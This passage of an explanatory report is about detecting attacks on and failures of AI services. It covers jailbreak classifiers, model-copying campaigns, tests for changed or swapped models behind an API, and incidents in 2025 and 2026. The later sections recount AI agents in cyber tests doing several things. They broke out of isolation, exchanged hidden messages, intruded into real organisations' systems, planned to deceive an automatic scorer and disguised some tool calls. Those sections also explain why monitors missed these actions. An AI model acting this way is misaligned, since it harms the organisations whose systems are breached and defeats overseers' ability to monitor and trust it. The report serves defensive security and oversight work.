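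Their last change was to use a probe as the stage that needs less compute. While a model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers that the next layer uses. A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds very little work. For one open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put that work at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In earlier work, Anthropic found that such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

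| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious bypasses per 1,000 test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

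The cost column shows that the final system costs 3.5% as much as the previous classifiers, not 3.5% as much as running the model. If the previous classifiers added about as much to the cost of running the model as the 23.7% that Anthropic reported in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rates on real traffic by running the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to the start of January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The false positive rate for that traffic was therefore at most 0.05%, and presumably lower because some of the flags were correct.

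There is less evidence on bypasses. Paid testers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, compared with thirteen in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. With only one bypass, the true rate for the final system could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the previous generation's measured rate. The table is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic cut the cost without losing protection, but weaker evidence that protection improved. Anthropic also tested its own product on one narrow subject, and its bypass rate per attempt can't be compared directly with the detection rates in Liu's tests.

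Only the organisation that runs a model can attach a probe to it. The insurer's software firm rents its model and can't see the internal numbers, so it has to use separate classifiers or rely on the laboratory's.

### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, nearly every alert from a detector can be wrong, even if its false positive rate is only 0.1%. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks raises 95 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is therefore 95 out of about 10,095, or roughly 0.9%.

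| | Real attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second stage that keeps 90% of real alerts and 1% of false ones | 85.5 | about 100 | 46% |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the first stage creates over 800 hours of work a day. Adding the second stage reduces that to about fifteen and a half hours, which two people can do. It also misses nine or ten more attacks a day, so the two stages together catch 85.5% of attacks. A single stage would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 to reach 50% precision.

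The 46% figure assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's, which is often untrue. If developers trained both stages on the same examples, a chemistry student's question that the first stage wrongly flags will probably be flagged by the second too. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alerts, 1,000 would remain and precision would drop to about 8%.

Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of a probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers, which favours pairing different types. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alerts. A company can estimate how much the two stages' false alerts overlap by running both on harmless traffic and counting how often they flag the same request.

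Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. A chat service can refuse 5,000 replies a day automatically, and most affected users will rephrase the question. It can't ban 5,000 customers a day or send 5,000 cases to investigators. False alerts are a problem at a smaller scale too. If the insurer's assistant makes 100,000 model calls a day, a 0.1% false positive rate gives about 100 false alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take the insurer's only security analyst the whole working day, and there may be no real attack for months.

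Grouping alerts by account before anyone reads them makes their number easier to manage, because false alerts tend to be spread across many accounts, while an attack campaign sends many requests from each account it uses. Grouping works best against attacks that require many requests.

### The model-copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories had sent over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors, and it also used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the claims in *Fortune*, treated them as allegations in a longer dispute over what separates fraud from normal industry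 practice.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a modest number for a business customer, so a limit on requests per account would have missed many of them. Total volume ranged from 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax.

The wording of a single prompt was no better a clue. In an example Anthropic published, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that. Anthropic says variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

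Anthropic says DeepSeek's supposedly separate accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Neither a commercial product nor a firm comparing models would explain this. A product with a fixed template could account for the repetition, but it normally runs under one customer's account. A firm comparing models could account for the narrow subject, but it would stop when it had its results. Some prompts also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is much more useful to someone training a model to reason than to someone who wants the answer.

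MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which was a further clue to an attack. Honest customers also switch to new models, but a company with a working product usually tests them first.

These signs suggest that somebody was copying the model, but Anthropic needed other evidence to identify who. The company cites matching network addresses, request details that fit the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

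The exchange counts also depend partly on Anthropic's judgement about which exchanges belonged to a copying campaign. The laboratories bought access through resellers, and one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many legitimate accounts its detectors flagged.

Anthropic reported far larger numbers in September, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Better detection may explain part of the rise since February, because a company can count only the campaigns it finds.

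The September report also described a campaign that a search for repetitive prompts would not have revealed. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as its own and kept the exchanges as training data. Because real people wrote the questions, their wording and subjects were as varied as those of ordinary traffic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, citing Bloomberg, reports nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period and a total of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

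A detector that counts near-identical prompts would find little there, so the accounts themselves are a better place to look. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described two signs in a CNBC interview, as reported in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. One is an account that sends thousands of requests where a person would send dozens, and the other is a large number of new accounts appearing at once.

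By October, Anthropic was trying to make copying less useful as well as to detect it. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which copiers value most. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists a two-stage classifier, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, and penalties for persistent abusers, who face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

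The reduction covers only the copiers that Anthropic detects, because nobody can measure how much undetected copiers collect. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still block almost 10,000 harmless ones.

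## When is a change in performance a security problem?

An attacker who changes a model, or the instructions around it, may leave no suspicious message for a detector to find. Each reply looks ordinary, but the service as a whole refuses less often, runs more slowly or costs more. Three times in 2025, users of the X platform received a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with an altered system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the explanation was a rogue employee in two cases and a bad update in the third. Users could hardly have told from the replies alone whether a change was sabotage or a mistake.

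Five ordinary measurements can reveal tampering, and all five also move for harmless reasons.

| Measurement | What an attack could do to it | What else could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls, often on one subject, after someone poisons the data a model learns from or looks up | Customers start asking about a new product |
| Refusal rate | Falls after someone weakens the safeguards in the weights or the system prompt | The laboratory releases a version that refuses fewer harmless requests |
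| Latency | Rises during an exhaustion attack; may fall if a reseller substitutes a smaller model | A busy hour, or faster hardware |
| Output length | Rises when attackers ask for enormous answers; shifts if another model is answering | A new instruction to be brief |
| Cost | Rises when someone uses a stolen key or traps an agent in a loop | More customers, or a fault in the software that stores repeated text |

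Harmless causes of a change in performance are much more common than attacks. A firm that edits its prompt every week and gets a new model every quarter makes 56 sudden changes a year to its own service, and may go years without an attack.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) announced joint guidance on AI data security that offers a rule of thumb. As CPO Magazine summarises it, ordinary drift appears as a slow decline in accuracy, while deliberate poisoning appears as sharp spikes in problems. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but a software update can also change performance suddenly, and an attacker can poison data gradually by adding a few false documents a week. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

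Some attacks don't change a model's average performance. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, and the model performs as usual until someone types it.

### Fixed test sets

The most direct check is to ask the model the same questions on a schedule and compare its answers with known correct ones. Because the questions never change, new customers can't cause a change in the score. The insurer's software firm might keep 300 old repair estimates with correct summaries, 50 requests that the assistant should refuse and 50 estimates with hidden instructions. The firm should score the three groups separately, since a model that has stopped refusing may still summarise estimates as well as before.

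Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect with a small test set. A firm that compares only the total scores from two runs needs about 1,770 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs fewer if it compares the runs question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard both times.

Frequent testing also gets expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A provider that recognises the test questions could use the proper model only for those, so the firm should keep the questions private and send them by the same route as customers' requests.

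### Comparing one period with another

Live traffic has no answer key, but a firm can still compare the mix of requests and replies with last month's. A common summary is the population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit scores. The firm sorts replies into categories and adds up, over all of them:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose an assistant's replies change as follows.

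| Reply | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5% | 2% | 0.027 |
| Answer | 80% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Tool call | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.085 |

By custom, an index below 0.1 means that nothing much has happened, so no alarm goes off. Yet the assistant now refuses fewer than half as many requests as before. With 10,000 requests in each period, a two-proportion test on the refusals alone gives

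z = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 11.5

where 0.035 is the refusal rate over both periods together. Chance alone would push z beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty, and to 11.5 practically never.

The two results differ because the index measures how much the whole mix has changed, and refusals were only a small part of it. If all the missing refusals had become answers, the index would have passed 0.1 only after the refusal rate fell to about 0.5%, a tenth of its old level. The index also doesn't depend on the number of requests. With 100 requests in each period, it would still be 0.085, but the change in refusals could easily be due to chance (z would be about 1.2).

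Rates that matter for security therefore need their own alarms. For an assistant with tools, these would include the rates of refusals, messages to outside addresses, payments, and deletions. The rise in tool calls from 15% to 25% should also trigger an alarm, since an agent that acts two-thirds more often has more chances to do harm.

Separate alarms can also go off when nothing important has changed. With a million requests in each period, a fall in refusals from 5.0% to 4.9% gives a z-score of about 3.3, which is statistically significant but too small a change to matter in practice. The test also overstates the evidence, because requests from the same customer resemble each other. A firm with twenty alarms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per period, should expect one false alarm per period on average. A sensible rule is to raise an alarm only when the z-score is high and the change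 exceeds a minimum size.

Day-by-day comparisons are poor at detecting small, lasting changes. Say the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and its refusal rate slips from 5% to 4%. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only on a day below about 2.9%, which would take around three weeks on average. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a sequential method E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence across days instead. Each day the firm subtracts the refusal rate, in percent, from 4.5 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. While the true rate is 5%, the total stays near zero. At 4% it grows by about half a point a day, so an alarm set at 3 points would go off after about a week. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM for tracking models behind an API but did not test it.

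### Tests of whether an API still serves the same model

A firm that rents its model can test it only by sending requests and studying the responses. Researchers have made such testing much cheaper in the past two years.

Chauvin and colleagues' method uses log probabilities, the numbers from which a model picks each token. Some APIs return the highest few on request. The tester sends the letter "x" ten times, asking for one token each time. The log probabilities vary between requests because they depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. So the tester averages each token's log probability over the ten requests and measures how far these averages are from those of an earlier ten requests. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a program repeatedly splits the twenty results into two random groups and counts how often the gap between the groups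 is at least as large.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, with changes as small as one step of extra training. The table shows the probability that each method scores an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one (random guessing would get 0.5). The last row comes from a later paper that used nine models, so its score is only roughly comparable.

| Method | Output it uses | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
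|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions, ten answers each | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of 50-token replies | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Prompts with tied answers | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Every method had difficulty with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes the weights very little. This is a problem for security because an intruder might well use it.

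Only 23% of the endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only text. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model nearly always picks its top-scoring token, so a slight change in the weights usually has no effect a user could notice. But when a prompt leaves two tokens almost tied for the top score, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. The researchers find such prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping any that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five tied prompts, then ask each prompt three more times for each later check for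 changes.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence that a model has changed. An unchanged model that is equally likely to answer with either of two words will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). If the prompts are independent, the probability of this happening on all five is about one in a thousand, which is why the test averages over prompts.

Both methods have found changes in commercial services. With log probabilities, the team watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. It flagged a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and compared with that endpoint's history. Two of the providers it contacted replied, but neither would give details. With tied prompts, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One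 provider's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the provider had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven are unconfirmed, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from these trials. Neither method can distinguish a new model from a new server.

A reseller that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect than one that sends all of them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that a test comparing text samples did no better than chance when 20% of the replies came from a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported better results from ranking each reply against replies from a trusted copy of the model.

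Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, which complicates these comparisons. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They run the advertised model themselves and score how surprising each reply would be coming from it. They adjust one temperature setting until the average score is zero, which absorbs most differences that affect the whole batch. Then they count the replies that are still very surprising, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds the highest that honest settings normally produce, which was between five and eight replies out of 200.

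On 26 honest endpoints, this test raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits, and the rate was well under 1% for most endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The researchers also calibrated older rank-based and sample-comparison tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and those tests detected no substitution at the same 10% rate on short replies. Mei and colleagues work for a company and adapted the rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

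Their own test almost never detected when long replies came from the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. It also flagged an endpoint that serves the advertised model but adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A customer might be glad to learn of that prompt, but would be wrong to accuse the provider of swapping the model. The test also requires a copy of the weights, so it doesn't work for closed models like Claude or GPT.

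The problem seems worst among resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, a Google model scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the lower score as proof that the model was swapped, since an unstable service could also cause it. They call a claim deceptive only where the fingerprint matched a specific other model, and even then they don't claim to know the operator's intent.

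Rerunning fixed prompts can also reveal an attack on the system around the model. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare texts collected at different times. It reports that this method detected changes caused by subtle prompt injections.

### Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies this and describes three overlapping faults in its infrastructure.

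| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug that new code exposed | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

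Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. Anthropic says it could not distinguish the early complaints from the usual ones, and it began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. According to the company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

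Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The first fault would have been hard to find when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If a misrouted request had a 45% chance of a correct answer instead of the usual 90%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.36 points, and detecting that reliably would take more than 100,000 test questions. With 16% of requests misrouted, accuracy would fall by 7.2 points and about 350 questions would be enough, provided they went through the live service. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

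The faults also affected users unevenly. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had problems all week while their colleagues had none, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls slowed the search further, since engineers could not freely open the faulty conversations unless users submitted them as feedback.

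Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In April, Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three deliberate changes by staff. On 4 March they lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March they shipped an efficiency measure that was meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April they told the model to keep its final answers under about 100 words.

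Internal evaluations again did not reproduce the problem at first. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, so confirming the cause took over a week. The instruction to be brief had been tested for several weeks. When engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

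The bug also made the software resend text that it would normally have read from storage, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected. In their own figures, these customers would see costs rise without a rise in work, much as they would if someone had stolen a key or launched an exhaustion attack.

### How to tell a fault from an attack

None of these six faults was an attack, but at first nobody outside the company could have ruled one out. Four checks help narrow down the cause, and the quickest is to look at what changed just before performance did. The records should cover model versions, system prompts, retrieval data, traffic rules and server software, because any of them can alter the replies. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the company responded when users said that its coding agent Codex had got worse. It audited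 recent infrastructure changes and the switches that turn features on for some users, and it moved all its staff to the setup that customers use. A recorded change at the right time is a good lead, but an intruder using a stolen staff account could have made it, so the team should ask the named employee whether they did.

The team running the model can then verify its weights with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The team computes the hash of the weights file on each server and compares it with the hash recorded at release. It should keep the recorded hash where the servers' administrators can't edit it. A mismatch that no new release explains is serious. A match doesn't rule out changes to the system prompt or routing, or poisoning that happened before release. Anthropic's 2025 faults lay in routing, configuration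 and a compiler, so its hashes would presumably have matched throughout.

Comparing regions, hardware and versions shows how widespread the problem is. If refusals fell everywhere within an hour of a release, the release is probably the cause. If they fell on only three of forty servers, the team should look for something those three share, such as a bad configuration file or an intruder's login. OpenAI ran extra evaluations across its hardware combinations for the same purpose.

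Replaying saved inputs shows whether the users or the service changed. In the example where refusals fell from 5% to 2%, the team could resend 1,000 requests from the earlier period, with the tools disconnected so that no email goes out twice. About 50 refusals would mean that the service behaves as before and the customers are asking for different things. About 20 would mean that the service has changed, and chance is unlikely to make one result look like the other. The team can then send the same requests to a clean copy, built on a separate machine from verified weights and the recorded prompt. If the copy refuses about 50, the problem is in the live installation.

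The insurer's software firm can't check hashes or build a clean copy of a rented model. It can replay requests, review its own change records and run one of the cheap API tests, then send the laboratory the dates and response identifiers. If refusals have fallen while accuracy, speed and length have stayed the same, and nobody can name a change that explains the drop, the firm should treat this as a possible attack. It should copy the logs, prompts and configuration files before rolling anything back, since a rollback may erase the only evidence of what someone did.

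## How quickly have real incidents been noticed, and by whom?

Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have had four serious incidents for which at least some of the dates are public, so we can estimate roughly how long each went unnoticed. In the first, outsiders used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025. In the other three, in 2026, a company's own models got into other organisations' systems without permission. In the best-documented case, several people saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone understood them.

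### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a sophisticated espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

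Anthropic credits the discovery to its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models. The attackers' requests passed through Anthropic's servers, so the team knew from the start which model they were using, an advantage the victims lacked. A victim sees only the intrusion, and the commands look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them.

The detection date doesn't show how long the campaign had already been running, which is the delay that matters most to a victim. Press coverage adds little, since articles such as Fortune's (2025) relied on the company's account.

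### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

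The agents left their messages in an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had given them for installing programs. Agents had already been doing this for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run had used the store to ask other agents for a file it could not find. OpenAI's August technical report lists four occasions when staff or monitoring tools detected signs of trouble, three before the break-in and one after.

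| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for open connections | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
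| 5 July | The store had stopped working, and responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual calls to an identity system | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

By 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Staff may have let the run continue because hacking is expected in a hacking test, which gave the alert an innocent explanation. It would have been more useful to ask whether the agents were attacking the software named in their tasks, since the package store was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

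On 5 July, responders found the takeover while trying to restore the store, which had failed late the previous night because so many agents were using it. They treated the takeover as a flaw in the store's software and reported it to the software's maker the next day. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier.

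OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The two companies date the start of the attack differently. OpenAI's log shows the first leak of data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face starts its timeline at 02:28 on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape from the test and their preparations elsewhere, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut the network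 connection.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about 58 hours. That might be quick enough against a human intruder, but the agents carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, so each hour of delay gave them time for about 320 more.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits the company's language-model system for sorting security alerts with connecting several signals that pointed to a compromise. In the timeline it published on 27 July, the company was more self-critical. According to noze's summary, several tools produced alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the alerts were not connected while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

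The agents' behaviour may also have made the alerts look minor. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent was working out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data.

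Investigators made the connection three days later, partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those attacks were unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

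Each company therefore had evidence that was much more informative when combined with the other's. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, OpenAI might have kept looking at the case as a customer for some time. It announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

METR's investigation supports the account of what the agents did from 7 July onwards. It did not cover how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The dates of the internal alerts therefore come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

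### What turned up in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. According to The State of AI, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs, and two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. The third apparently had, though it may not have known that a model was responsible.

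Anthropic had recorded these runs but not searched them for this problem. If it had deleted its test records after thirty days, as providers often do with customers' conversations, the April runs would have been gone by the time it looked. It could also have lost the evidence by keeping only a small sample of runs.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that reviewers looked for evidence that models had reached the internet from inside test environments. This narrow search could have missed a model that did damage without reaching the internet.

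OpenAI also learned late of another intrusion. On 18 June 2026, nine days before the port sweep, one of its agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, possibly because it was reviewing millions of old training and test runs that month. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out.

### The delays compared

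The table counts from the first known event in each case. It gives a range where only the month is public.

| Incident | First known event | Time until anyone noticed | Who noticed | Time until someone linked it to a model | Time until the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Not known | Not known | Anthropic | Not known, but Anthropic knew the model at once | Within about ten days of detection |
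| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | At most 58 hours | Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 82 to 120 days for Anthropic | Anthropic, and apparently one of the victims | 82 to 120 days | Not known |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 44 to 74 days for OpenAI | Not known | 44 to 74 days | 84 days |

Counting from the first message on 12 May, OpenAI took 69 days to understand what its agents had been doing in the Hugging Face case. Staff saw the board after two weeks, so most of the delay came between seeing it and recognising what it meant.

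The victim noticed soonest in the Hugging Face case, where it was a technology company with its own security team and the agents took thousands of actions. Two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing. A small organisation such as the insurer might also notice nothing, especially if the intruder takes few steps and leaves the service working normally.

Four incidents are too few to give a reliable average detection time, and most of the dates come from the companies. At least two of the incidents happened during tests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had removed the safeguards that might have stopped or flagged the activity in a product. OpenAI says its production systems would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested, but it calls these experiments preliminary and designed them after the incident.

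The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. An intrusion from summer 2026 that takes a year to discover can't appear yet. The number of known cases also depends on who has searched. Anthropic started looking after a competitor's announcement, and Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing.

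### Signals that were already in the logs

OpenAI had recorded some of the evidence in plain English, in the reasoning its models write out before acting, known as a chain of thought. One agent that came across the message board wrote "We've found other agents!", according to METR. OpenAI says the models also wrote very openly about their plans to deceive the automatic scorer. Nobody was reading most of this reasoning, because OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents.

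Task difficulty would have been another useful clue. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI let reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A team with too few reviewers could therefore have started with long runs on tasks that no model had solved.

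When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model most responsible for the attack, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run. The model was sometimes rewarded for these attempts. This trend, like a falling refusal rate, was a change in behaviour over time, but OpenAI measured it only after the incident.

Other evidence was hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, according to noze. Investigators recovered the rest after working out the encoding.

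Hugging Face also lost time because safeguards on the commercial AI models it first used for the analysis blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines. The company says the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events then took hours instead of the usual days.

Investigators rely on the agents' records, so it matters a great deal whether the agents falsified any of them. METR found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. A company that monitors agents should also keep a log that the agents cannot write to, such as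 one made by the network or the tools.

### What the companies changed

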